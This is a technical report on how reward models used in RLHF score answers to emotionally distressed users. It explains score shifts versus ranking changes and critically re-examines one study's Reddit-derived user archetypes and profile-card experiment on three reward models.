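# How consistently reward models score responses to emotionally vulnerable users

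## What a reward model scores, and three ways its treatment of distressed users can be inconsistent

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to output a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and a response, and the number estimates how well people would like the response. Developers mainly use reward models to train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, also mentions using them to filter training data and to pick the best of several responses after training. The way an assistant answers a distressed user therefore depends partly on which reward model its developers picked. A distressed user here is someone who expresses anxiety,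 low confidence or emotional suffering, though each study defines the group differently.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) describes a message from a student who has been stuck on a problem for hours, is starting to panic, and wonders whether he is cut out for the subject. The paper pairs it with a message from the same student on a better day, when he has two ideas and wants to talk them over. One possible reply to the anxious message first reassures him that getting stuck for hours is ordinary with this material and proves little about ability, then suggests three things to try. Another possible reply starts with the same three suggestions and leaves the encouragement for its last line.

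Neither is a bad answer. Harry and colleagues think a skilled professor would reassure the anxious student before answering the question, but answer the confident one directly. That is plausible, though many people in a panic want a solution first and sympathy later. A reward model still has to give each reply a numerical score.

### From human choices to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. Second, they use this model to generate two responses to each of many prompts, human labellers mark the response they prefer in each pair, and a reward model learns from the marked pairs. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with one extra layer on top, which turns the network's internal state into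 a single number. The third phase is reinforcement learning.

What connects the scores to the labellers' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected. If 73 labellers in 100 choose the reassurance reply for the anxious student, the best-fitting scores put that reply one point ahead.

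One point apart, but at what height? Take any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the score of every response to that prompt:

σ([r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

The added quantity c(x) cancels out, so scores of 103 and 102 fit the labellers' choices exactly as well as scores of 3 and 2. The prompt x is all the text before the response, including the student's panic and any user profile (a passage that describes the user's personality or state). c(x) can therefore differ greatly between the anxious student and the confident one without affecting how well the model fits its training data. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that nothing guarantees a common scale for rewards under different prompts.

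The level of the scores still isn't random, because a single network produces all of them, and similar prompts may well get similar scores. But any such regularity is a by-product, since labellers never judge whether a reply suits one student better than it suits another.

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which predates the recent work on user profiles, compared scores across prompts. The study paired similar-looking questions that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. One check was whether a reward model scored the right answer to a question above the wrong one. The other was whether it scored an answer higher under its own question than under the paired question. Only the first check resembles the comparisons used in training. The study's reward models, built on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA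 model with one for each of four datasets, passed the first check 53.6% of the time on average and the second 49.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and three human annotators, who were also authors on the study, scored about 82% on both. The lack of cross-prompt training may not explain the 49.4%, because the models did hardly better on the kind of comparison they were trained on and may simply have been weak.

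Shen and colleagues call a reward model consistent when its scores respond properly to a change in the question. Harry and colleagues, whose work is closer to this report's subject, use the term for a model whose scores stay the same when the user changes.

### From scores to a trained assistant

The assistant in training is called the policy, and for present purposes it is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

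average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the assistant before reinforcement learning, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A policy that drifts too far from π_ref produces text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, and it may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

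The best policy has an exact form. For a single prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. Define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put that into the objective and it turns into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the term with Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

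Now add c(x) to every score again. Each numerator grows by the factor exp(c(x)/β), Z(x) grows by the same factor, and the ratio is what it was. The point is perhaps easiest to see in the odds between two replies:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

The modeled preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and they prove that equivalent functions imply the same human preferences and lead to the same optimal policy.

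The proof concerns the optimum, and real training runs stop before reaching it. One popular algorithm, GRPO, standardises rewards among responses sampled for the same prompt, so a uniform shift in those rewards cancels out at every training step. A later section covers experiments with GRPO.

The value of β decides how much a small lead counts. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both replies the same probability, the optimal policy produces reassurance 73% of the time if reassurance leads by one point, which is the very share of labellers who preferred it. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default in their own experiments. At that value, the same one-point lead gives odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. A mild majority taste among labellers can thus become something close to a rule in the assistant. (How strong the effect is in practice also depends on how widely the scores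 spread, which differs from one reward model to the next.)

In some uses of a reward model, c(x) does not cancel. Suppose a developer keeps only the conversations whose responses score above a fixed cutoff and trains the next assistant on those. If the reward model subtracts two points from every reply to a distressed user, many such conversations will fall below the cutoff, however good the replies are. This is plausible, since Malik and colleagues list data filtering as a use of reward models, but it depends on whether the developer compares scores across prompts.

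### Three inconsistencies

The margin is the score of the reassurance reply minus the score of the steps reply, for a given user and reward model. Inconsistency can then mean three different things.

A *score shift* between users occurs when a single reward model scores all replies to the distressed user higher, or all lower, than the same replies to the confident user, and by the same amount. This doesn't change the margin between replies, so by the argument above, it doesn't change the optimal policy either.

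A *ranking change* between users also happens inside a single reward model, but here the score margin between two responses differs from one user to the other. Reassurance might score higher than the alternative for the distressed user and lower for the confident one, or higher for both by different amounts. This difference does affect the policy. Demir and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scores a warm tone higher when the prompt names one group and a direct list higher when it names another. Standardising rewards within each prompt cannot remove this kind of preference, so the policy learns to answer the two groups differently.

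Finally, there is *disagreement between models* about the same user. For the distressed student, one reward model scores reassurance higher and another scores the steps higher. Even if each model is consistent across users, the student gets a different assistant depending on which reward model the developers used. A reversed preference like this is stronger evidence of disagreement than a difference in the size of the margin, because each model has its own scale and a margin of 2 in one need not mean more than a margin of 1 in another.

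Score shifts and ranking changes occur together in real data, but Demir and colleagues separated them for race and gender. They had a language model write responses to pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they named, say, a white or a black person. They then scored each response under both versions of its prompt, keeping only responses with no racial or gendered wording that would need swapping. The reward model, one of the Skywork series, scored the same response about 0.24 points higher under the white or male version, whichever version had produced it. GRPO ignores this score shift, so the larger of the two effects was harmless for training. Responses also scored higher under the version that had produced them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, and this effect does change how responses compare within a prompt. These figures don't show what the split would be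 for distressed users, but the same method would work for them.

### Which of them could be legitimate

A ranking change can be desirable. If the anxious student does better with reassurance first and the confident student does better with the steps first, a good reward model should rank the replies differently for each.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the better of two good replies can depend on the user. It uses 2,830 pairs of generated responses to questions about arts, lifestyle and society. One response in each pair met criteria specific to the user who had asked, and the other was written to avoid them. Human annotators rated the responses on a five-point scale. For factuality, relevance and helpfulness, the responses that met the criteria averaged 4.89 to 4.99, and the others averaged 4.30 to 4.72. On the user's own criteria, the averages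 were at least 4.84 and at most 1.49, respectively. The responses were therefore close in general quality, though not equal, but differed greatly in how well they served the user. The criteria concern what a user wants an answer to cover, so extending the result to emotional state is an inference, though a natural one.

Harry and colleagues nevertheless propose a requirement, state-invariance, that seems to forbid such adaptation. Under it, a reward model should give an identical response the same score whatever the user's psychological state. In their notation, RM(r | q, a_i) = RM(r | q, a_j) for a response r, a question q and any two user profiles a_i and a_j. They defend the requirement by analogy with teaching, where a fair evaluator doesn't mark a teacher down for having students who struggle.

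If a reward model met this requirement for every possible response, the margin between any two replies would be the same for all users, and RLHF would push the assistant towards the same reply for the anxious and the confident student. Any remaining adaptation would have to come from the reference policy. But Harry and colleagues also want assistants to adapt. They object to language models that give both students essentially the same answer, and they wrote 50 of their test questions so that the appropriate response would depend on the user's psychology. It is hard to meet both goals if the assistant is trained on the reward model's scores. The teaching analogy doesn't justify the requirement, because it concerns a teacher's general standard, and a particular reply that ignores a student's panic is worse for him than for someone calm.

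Whether a violation of state-invariance is a fault depends on whether the user's state matters to the request. Demir and colleagues sort pairs of prompts this way for race and gender. A pair is *invariant* if both prompts should get the same content and tone (cooking instructions), *dependent* if the attribute changes what a correct answer contains (a list of notable female or male filmmakers), and *agnostic* if either approach is acceptable (advice before a blind date). They admit that the labels encode contestable normative claims. Emotional state would be even harder to label. A distressed user who asks for the boiling point of water needs the same number as anyone else, but some people would want a kind word with it and others would find that patronising.

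A score shift that lowers the score of every reply to a distressed user might be accurate, if distressed people are harder to satisfy. But comparing two replies to the same user provides no information about this, so training a reward model on such comparisons gives no good basis for a shift in either direction. Whether the shift is accurate makes no practical difference for RLHF, but it would matter a good deal for filtering data with a common cutoff.

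Two reward models can also rank the same replies to a distressed user differently. If their labellers had different tastes, each model may predict its own labellers correctly, and if both replies are acceptable, neither ranking is a mistake. But developers who pick one of these models also decide how their assistant will treat distressed people, possibly without knowing it. The disagreement would do less damage if the score margins were small. Malik and colleagues test for something similar in a subset of their benchmark called Ties. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model does well on such a question when every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. By that standard, a model that gave two equally good replies to the anxious student very different scores would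 do badly, whichever it scored higher. However, opening with reassurance and opening with steps are less clearly interchangeable than red and green.

### Two hypothetical reward models

A score shift and a ranking change are easy to confuse, as an invented example shows. In it, β = 1, the reference policy gives the two replies equal probability, and we ignore all other replies. Reward models M and N score the replies as follows.

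| Model and user | Reassurance | Steps | Average score | Reassurance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, distressed user | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 73% |
| M, confident user | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 73% |
| N, distressed user | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 73% |
| N, confident user | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the formula for the optimal policy. For M, this gives e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73 for the distressed user and e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴) = 0.73 for the confident user. The assistant trained on M therefore treats the two users alike, even though M scores every response to the confident user two points higher. Model N gives both users the same average score, but the assistant trained on it opens with reassurance 73% of the time for the distressed user and 27% of the time for the confident one. M and N disagree only about the confident user.

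An experimenter who scored only the reassurance reply for both users would see its score go from 3 to 5 under M and from 3 to 2 under N. Both models violate state-invariance, and M looks twice as bad even though it doesn't change the policy. If the experimenter had used the steps reply instead, N would have seemed to favour the confident user rather than the distressed one. The margin can't be recovered from one reply per user. N, which does change the policy, does roughly what Harry and colleagues' skilled professor would do.

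### What the usual measures detect

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. By Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Harry and colleagues use it to compare three reward models' scores with and without a user profile. Because d has no units, it can be compared across models with different scales, and its sign gives the direction of the change. However, d does not distinguish a score shift from a ranking change. Computed over both replies in the example, it is large for M and zero for N.

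*Eta squared* (η²), or explained variance, is the share of variation in a set of scores that is associated with a grouping, here the user. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't show the direction of an effect, so two models that react to distressed users in opposite ways can have the same η². In the example, the user explains 80% of the variation in M's scores and none in N's. All the variation in N's scores comes from the interaction between user and reply. An analysis that includes this interaction would detect this pattern, but it needs at least two replies for each user.

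*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the reference choice the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so score shifts don't affect it. It can detect a wrong ranking for distressed users only if someone has decided which ranking is right. If the reference is reassurance for the distressed user and steps for the confident one, N gets 100% and M gets 50%. If the reference is reassurance for both, N gets 50% and M gets 100%. An average over all users can also hide that a model does well on confident users but no better than chance on distressed ones.

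High accuracy doesn't show that a reward model takes the user into account. The best result in Ma and colleagues' main comparison was 75.94%, on the lifestyle questions, and the models had no user profiles. Ma and colleagues attribute this result to overlap between what particular users wanted and what people like in general. They left the profiles out because standard reward models train on prompts and responses without them, and because adding raw profiles made the models less accurate.

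*Best-of-N* means generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. As a test, it requires the reference response to score higher than all the others. With four candidates, as in most of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the result here either. However, best-of-N ignores the size of a lead, so when it is used to choose what to send a user, it can favor the higher-scoring reply more strongly than the trained policy in the example does. If the reference policy writes each of the two replies half the time and the system draws four, a reply with any lead is sent in 94% of cases, because it only has to appear once in the draw. Malik and colleagues also found that a high benchmark score was not enough to predict the results of RLHF. Performance could drop significantly when the reward model and the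 policy came from different families of language model.

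## How one study defined a distressed user from Reddit posts

Harry and colleagues tested reward models on different kinds of user, using descriptions from Chameleon, a dataset they built from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people. They presented the dataset and the tests in the same paper, published in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. One description is of a "Distressed-Vulnerable" user, and the next section covers how three reward models scored answers to this user. The researchers inferred distress from what people wrote, with a good deal of help from a language model. Nobody in the dataset had told the researchers they were distressed.

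### From posts to profiles

The posts date from 2006 to 2016 and come from a corpus of about 3.8 million that other researchers had collected for work on automatic summarisation. Harry and colleagues looked for people who had written in at least three subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) and randomly drew three posts per person, each from a different subreddit and at least 50 words long. The posts span 645 subreddits. The largest sources are r/AskReddit, a general discussion forum, with 1,558 posts, and r/relationships, with 923. Only 129 posts come from r/depression and 43 from r/SuicideWatch, together about 3% of the data. The users were all writing to other people, years before chat assistants were in common use.

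Each post has a score on 26 psychological dimensions. Five are the Big Five personality traits, including neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. Ten are values such as security and achievement, five concern motivation and needs, such as competence (feeling capable), and six are kinds of risk-taking. Psychologists normally measure these with questionnaires that people fill in themselves. In this study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, filled in the questionnaires as if it had written the post.

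It did so in two ways. In the first, a program called SEANCE looks up a post's words in emotion and sentiment dictionaries and returns 254 numbers, which GPT-4o uses to answer 171 questionnaire items. If the numbers indicate many negative words and few dominant ones, for example, GPT-4o should agree with items about worrying. In the second, GPT-4o uses a tool called LangExtract to quote revealing phrases from the post and interpret them, then answers the same items from these notes. The instructions for the notes invite hints such as "toward higher Openness", so the notes may already contain part of the personality assessment. Harry and colleagues then standardized the scores from each method by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and took the mean of the two.

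The researchers describe the two routes as independent. GPT-4o receives different information in each, but what it has learned about how anxious people answer questionnaires affects both.

### The six archetypes

To get from 5,001 profiles to a few kinds of user, Harry and colleagues used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts data into a chosen number of groups so that each item lies close to its group's average. They chose six groups and named them. A "profile card" then summarises each group for use in prompts. These are the cards' neuroticism scores, with some of their other features:

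| Archetype | Neuroticism (1–5) | Also on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed-Vulnerable | 4.25 | Competence 2.5 of 7, withdrawn, avoids risk |
| Self-Actualized | 4.00 | Competence 5.2 of 7, compassionate, creative |
| Nonconformist-Skeptical | 3.69 | Blunt, independent, uneasy with authority |
| Risk-Seeking-Detached | 3.39 | Seeks pleasure and thrills, detached |
| Supportive-Conventional | 3.25 | Warm, cooperative, careful with money |
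| Driven-Assertive | 2.88 | Competence 4.7 of 7, ambitious, socially bold |

The Distressed-Vulnerable card describes someone who is highly anxious and often overwhelmed. The longer description of the archetype adds that this user seeks reassurance and validation, and "benefits from supportive, gentle guidance rather than direct action steps". The claim about what benefits the user is the researchers' own judgment. It can't have come from the clustering, because the dataset contains posts and no replies to them.

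This user differs little in neuroticism from the Self-Actualized user, whom the paper calls psychologically secure. Both score above 3.8, the threshold at which the rules for writing the cards call for high-anxiety wording, although the Self-Actualized card uses "emotionally sensitive" instead. The two users differ much more in competence, so the archetype is closer to "anxious and unsure of being able to cope" than to "anxious".

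The paper also gives two accounts of where the cards come from. Harry and colleagues write in one appendix that they converted the average of each cluster into a card, and in another that each card is the profile of one real user they chose as representative. If the second account is right, 4.25 is GPT-4o's estimate for a single Reddit user.

### State and trait

A *trait* is a stable characteristic of a person, and a *state* is how that person is on a given occasion. People who are rarely anxious can still be terrified the night before an exam. Much distress is temporary, so an assistant that relied on one long-term profile would miss a crisis in a usually calm user, and it might go on soothing someone whose bad week ended a month ago.

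Harry and colleagues write a person's score in a given context as the sum of a trait, a state and measurement error. Their measure of stability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in a score that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = Var(trait) / [Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)].

The average intraclass correlation (ICC) over the 26 dimensions is 0.26 for the SEANCE route, 0.28 for LangExtract and 0.27 for the combination. The paper concludes that 72–74% of the variation is within-person, and that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences between people do. It also cites the psychologist William Fleeson, whose work on the Big Five typically gave ICCs between 0.20 and 0.40.

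The clusters seem to show the same pattern. Of the 1,667 users, 94.7% have posts in at least two archetypes, and 50.7% have their three posts in three different ones. Assigning each post at random to one of six equally large groups would put 97.2% of users in at least two groups and 55.6% in three. Groups of unequal size would lower both percentages. The observed figures are therefore close to what we would expect if the archetype of one post gave almost no information about the archetype of the same person's next post. People may change a great deal between contexts, or the method may sort posts nearly at random.

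"State" also has a narrow meaning in this dataset, because each person's three posts come from three subreddits. A change of mood therefore can't be told apart from a change of subject or audience, as Harry and colleagues acknowledge. Chameleon doesn't include cases such as a student who panics about a problem on Tuesday and feels fine about it on Thursday, in front of the same professor both times.

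### How much of the variation is error

The ICC formula combines state and error in one term, and Harry and colleagues estimate the two together. Their 73% therefore includes both real change and measurement error. Whether the figure reflects anything about people depends on how much of it is real change.

Suppose that every score were a random number with variance 1. No user would then really differ from any other. The averages of each user's three scores would still vary, with a variance of 1/3, since averaging three independent numbers cuts the variance to a third. A researcher who treated the variance of those averages as the variance between people would get

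(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25.

Random scores would give a ratio of 0.25, close to the reported average of 0.27, if Harry and colleagues computed the ratio without correcting for chance. ICC(1), which Shieh (2012) calls the prevailing estimator, makes that correction and would average about zero on random scores. Bliese and Halverson showed by simulation that eta squared, an uncorrected measure, depends partly on the number of observations in each group.

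The paper appears to report the uncorrected ratio rather than ICC(1), although it names only "a one-way random effects model", which could mean either. Its limitations section states that the variance of group means includes sampling error, that the estimates of between-person variance are therefore inflated, and that 26% is probably an upper bound. These statements fit the uncorrected ratio but not ICC(1). The reported values are also consistent with the uncorrected ratio. All 26 values for the combined scores lie between 0.25 and 0.30, and neuroticism, the dimension that matters most for distress, has the lowest at 0.252. If the ratio is uncorrected, a true between-person share ρ would appear as (1 + 2ρ)/(4 − ρ). The average of 0.27 would then correspond to a true share of about 4%, and the value for neuroticism to less than 1%.

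Harry and colleagues regard their finding as conservative because, without the inflation, the within-person share could only be higher than 74%. Their arithmetic is correct, but a high within-person share does not by itself show that people are changeable, since a questionnaire answered by tossing coins would have a share of 100%.

They also argue that the low ICCs aren't noise, because the values are very similar across 26 dimensions, whereas noise would scatter them, and because the two routes give similar values although they work differently. Neither argument works if the ratio is uncorrected. Noisy dimensions would then give values near 0.25 by either route, because that figure depends only on the number of posts per person. With 1,667 users, chance would move the ratio by only about 0.01 from one dimension to the next.

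To rule out writing style as the cause of the low ICCs, Harry and colleagues subtracted each subreddit's average from its posts and computed the ICCs again. The mean ICC fell from 0.273 to 0.266, and the ICC for neuroticism rose from 0.252 to 0.259. They reason that if community style had caused the low values, removing it would have raised them. But the same result counts against the claim about context. If subreddits brought out different sides of people in a regular way, subtracting the averages should have removed a good part of the within-person variation and raised the ICCs. The ICCs may have changed so little partly because most of the 645 subreddits have fewer than ten posts, which makes their averages unreliable.

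### Two routes that agree on profiles and disagree on people

Since both routes score the same posts, their agreement is a more direct test. Across posts, the SEANCE and LangExtract scores for the same dimension have an average correlation of .06, with a range from .01 to .12. Knowing which posts one route rates as more neurotic therefore barely helps predict which posts the other will. But when Harry and colleagues correlated each post's 26 scores from one route with its 26 scores from the other, the mean correlation was .71.

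Both can be true because the two figures compare different things. Nearly everyone scores high for benevolence and low for gambling. Two routes that both reproduce this pattern will produce similarly shaped profiles for every author, even if they rank two authors differently on anxiety. Borkenau and Leising (2016) explain in *A More Complete Picture of Personality* that a raw profile contains the average person's profile plus the individual's deviations from it, and that most of the agreement between any two raw profiles is likely to come from the average part. They recommend also subtracting the average profile and analysing the deviations.

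The effect is strong. The Distressed-Vulnerable and Driven-Assertive archetype cards describe nearly opposite people, yet they correlate at .66 across the 16 scores that appear on both. That is almost as high as the .71 correlation between two readings of the same post.

*A comparison of mean partialing and dual-hypothesis testing to evaluate stereotype effects* argues for testing profile similarity against the level expected by chance as well as against zero. The natural test here would be to pair each post's SEANCE profile with another post's LangExtract profile and see how far the correlation falls below .71. Harry and colleagues don't report such a test.

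They attribute the gap to calibration. They say the two routes produce different absolute values but measure the same constructs, and that the relative shape of a profile matters more for modelling users than any single number. But a difference in calibration can't explain a correlation of .06. If one route gave every post a neuroticism score one point higher than the other, or twice as high, the correlation would be 1. The shape they mean, "more neurotic than average", is a deviation from the average, and the two routes disagree on those deviations. The clustering also used these deviations, since standardising each dimension removes the average profile. The .71 therefore doesn't support the archetypes.

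If the two routes are equally good and their errors are unrelated, a correlation of .06 means that about 6% of the variation in each route's scores reflects something they both measure. For the average of the two scores, the figure is about 11%.

This also limits how much the choice of estimator matters. If Harry and colleagues did use the corrected ICC after all, about a quarter of the variation in each route's scores would reflect stable differences between people. The two routes should then correlate at about .27 or higher if they measured the same stable trait, but no dimension gets above .12. The two routes would therefore have to measure largely different stable traits, perhaps habits of vocabulary in one and self-presentation in the other.

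### What the scores do pick up

The scores still carry some information, since they matched predictions from earlier psychological research. Harry and colleagues tested five such predictions against r/AskReddit as a baseline, using a statistical model that allows for stable differences between users. They expected higher neuroticism and lower competence in r/SuicideWatch, higher neuroticism in r/depression, and more concern with security and achievement in r/personalfinance. LangExtract and SEANCE both confirmed all five. The effects were mostly larger with LangExtract. For achievement in r/personalfinance, the effect was 0.65 with LangExtract and 0.15 with SEANCE.

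These are averages over dozens of posts, and averaging cancels out random errors in the individual scores. The averages can therefore reveal a real difference between groups even if the score for a single post is too inaccurate to classify its author. Subject matter could also explain the result. Posts in r/SuicideWatch contain words about suicide, and GPT-4o has very probably learned from its training text that suicidal people are supposed to score high on neuroticism. It could give these posts high scores for that reason, whatever the author's state.

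Only a comparison with people could settle this. Harry and colleagues had no humans rate the profiles, arguing that reliable ratings need specialist training, and they left asking consenting users about their state at the time to future work. Such comparisons are feasible. *The Language-Based Assessment Model Library* (Nilsson, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes methods in which people write about themselves in response to a prompt and language models turn the text into scores. Such scores have correlated above .80 with the corresponding rating scales. But those people were asked how they were, whereas a Reddit post about a landlord may reveal very little about its author's anxiety.

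The Distressed-Vulnerable label deserves little trust as a measurement of particular people, but it works as a short, quite recognisable description of an anxious person with little confidence. That is enough for the experiment on reward models, where the card goes into the prompt as text and a model can react to "high anxiety" whether or not the phrase was ever true of someone on Reddit. But a reward model might react differently to a real distressed user, who would write something like the student's panicked message and would not attach a neuroticism score of 4.25 out of 5.

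## How three reward models scored the same answers for six kinds of user

The reward experiment keeps the answer fixed and changes only the description of the user. Harry and colleagues collected 127 questions and had GPT-4o answer each one once, without a user profile. Three reward models, ArmoRM-8B, DeBERTa-RM and Skywork-8B, then scored every answer seven times, once with no profile in the prompt and once with each of the six archetype cards, for a total of 2,667 scores. A reward model that met the state-invariance requirement would give an answer the same score all seven times.

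Harry and colleagues put most weight on the result for the Distressed-Vulnerable user, who was "maximally favored by one model and maximally penalized by another". They conclude that an assistant trained on the first model learns to prioritise vulnerable users and one trained on the second learns the opposite, though nobody intends either. The scores show that the three models react very differently to a profile card, but they show much less about how the models respond to distress itself.

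### The questions and the prompt

Of the 127 questions, 77 come from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey items on political, social and ethical topics, such as whether consumerism threatens "our culture" or whether family life suffers when women work full time. Harry and colleagues wrote the other 50 so that the right advice would depend on the user. These are everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that a new haircut looks bad, report a friend who cheated on an exam, or keep a wallet with cash inside.

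None of the questions expresses distress. The closest is a survey item about places near home where the respondent would be afraid to walk at night, which doesn't suit an assistant because it has no home. The distress appears only in the card and usually has little to do with the question, although an anxious person could still ask about a haircut.

With a profile, the prompt opens with "The user has this psychological profile:" and the card, followed by the question and the answer, each labeled with its speaker. Without a profile, it starts with the question. Anxiety is only one item on the card, which also covers the other four personality traits, the user's top three values, motivation, and attitudes to gambling, investment and other risks. The card template ends with "behavioral guidance" on emotional expression, communication style and decisions. Harry and colleagues also used the cards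 to make language models play these people in a companion test, where the guidance makes more sense. A reward model might treat it as instructions for the answer, but GPT-4o was not given the card and so could not have followed them.

The paper doesn't give the exact versions of the reward models it used. DeBERTa-RM is probably OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, a model trained to predict which answer to a question people would judge better. Its training data were comparisons of web-researched answers, summaries, synthetic instructions and chat replies. A page of personality scores before the question was probably unlike anything in that data.

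### What the scores show

The table gives Cohen's d for each card relative to the baseline without a profile. A positive value means the same answers scored higher with the card in the prompt.

| Card in the prompt | Neuroticism on the card | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed-Vulnerable | 4.25 | +0.76 | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| Self-Actualized | 4.00 | +0.77 | −0.91 | −1.09 |
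| Nonconformist-Skeptical | 3.69 | +0.71 | −0.89 | −1.07 |
| Risk-Seeking-Detached | 3.39 | +0.61 | −1.16 | −1.12 |
| Supportive-Conventional | 3.25 | +0.58 | −0.90 | −1.02 |
| Driven-Assertive | 2.88 | +0.31 | −1.11 | −1.02 |

These are large effects for a card alone to produce. The paper slightly overstates them by reporting values above 1.0 for all the reward models, since ArmoRM's largest is 0.77.

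The claim about the distressed user is less well supported. ArmoRM's highest value is narrowly for the Self-Actualized user, and Skywork's lowest is a tie between the distressed user and the Risk-Seeking-Detached one. More importantly, every card raised ArmoRM's scores and lowered Skywork's, so almost the same claim could be made about the supposedly secure Self-Actualized user, who gets +0.77 from ArmoRM and −1.09 from Skywork.

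We need to compare cards to isolate the effect of distress. The distressed user's value minus the Driven-Assertive user's is about +0.45 for ArmoRM, +0.03 for DeBERTa and −0.10 for Skywork. The distressed user's value minus the average of the other five cards is +0.16, −0.09 and −0.06, respectively. The signs still differ, but these last three differences are all smaller than 0.2, which is a small effect by Cohen's convention.

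The gap between the baseline and the average card accounts for about 69% of the variation among the seven conditions' average scores for ArmoRM, 92% for DeBERTa and 99% for Skywork. For Skywork, then, it hardly mattered which of the six people the card described. ArmoRM and Skywork differ mostly in whether a card of any kind raises or lowers the score.

ArmoRM is the only model that separates the cards. Its scores rise with neuroticism, with only the top two cards out of order. The correlation is .92, compared with −.73 for Skywork and .23 for DeBERTa. Harry and colleagues may be right that ArmoRM's and Skywork's scores move in opposite directions as anxiety increases. But Skywork's six scores span only 0.10, so small changes could reorder them. The cards also differ in a dozen other ways, and with only six cards it is easy to find some feature that correlates with the scores.

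Harry and colleagues also report eta squared for the prompt condition, separately for each set of questions:

| Questions | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 opinion items | .028 | .229 | .062 |
| 50 dilemmas | .222 | .603 | .382 |

The researchers' p-value for ArmoRM on the opinion items, .020, is about what a comparison of all seven conditions would produce. If the researchers compared all seven, these figures include the baseline and again mix the effect of having a card with the effect of a particular card. Eta squared is much larger for the dilemmas, which the researchers take as a sign that dilemmas are better at bringing out reactions to the user's psychology. That may be true, but this kind of analysis counts differences between questions as unexplained variation. If scores varied more across the opinion items than across the dilemmas, an effect of the same size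 in points would produce a lower eta squared for the opinion items.

The two tables are also hard to reconcile. If each model's scores were equally spread out in all seven conditions, the d values would imply that the condition explains about 6% of the variation for ArmoRM and 12% for each of the others, but the paper gives a range of 7% to 30%. Perhaps the spread of some model's scores changed considerably when a card was present, or the researchers divided by an unusual standard deviation. The paper doesn't give the formula, so differences between d values are only approximate. Still, Skywork's six values are so similar that correcting the denominator would be very unlikely to reveal a strong reaction to distress.

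### What else a card changes

A card makes the prompt several times longer and puts unfamiliar material before the question. To measure how much of the effect comes from length and unfamiliarity, the experiment would have needed a neutral text of equal length, such as a description of the user's printer, or a card with average scores on every scale. If the printer description had raised ArmoRM's scores just as much, the card's psychological content would not explain the rise.

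Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used such controls in *Poolwise*. They rescored responses after replacing the prompt with a paraphrase, a fixed generic instruction, or an unrelated prompt, which in one condition matched the original's length. They also split 356 single-turn prompts into a shorter and a longer half. Every released reward model gave lower average scores in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of helpfulness barely differed. In multi-turn conversations, deleting everything before the user's last message changed the final response's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations.

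That last effect is about as large as those of the profile cards, and it came from ordinary conversation. Earlier turns can change what a good answer is, so the change in scores isn't necessarily an error. But it does mean that a d of 1 is unremarkable for a reward model when a block of text is added to or removed from the prompt. The effect of length is smaller, and it has the right sign for Skywork and DeBERTa but the wrong one for ArmoRM, which needs a different explanation.

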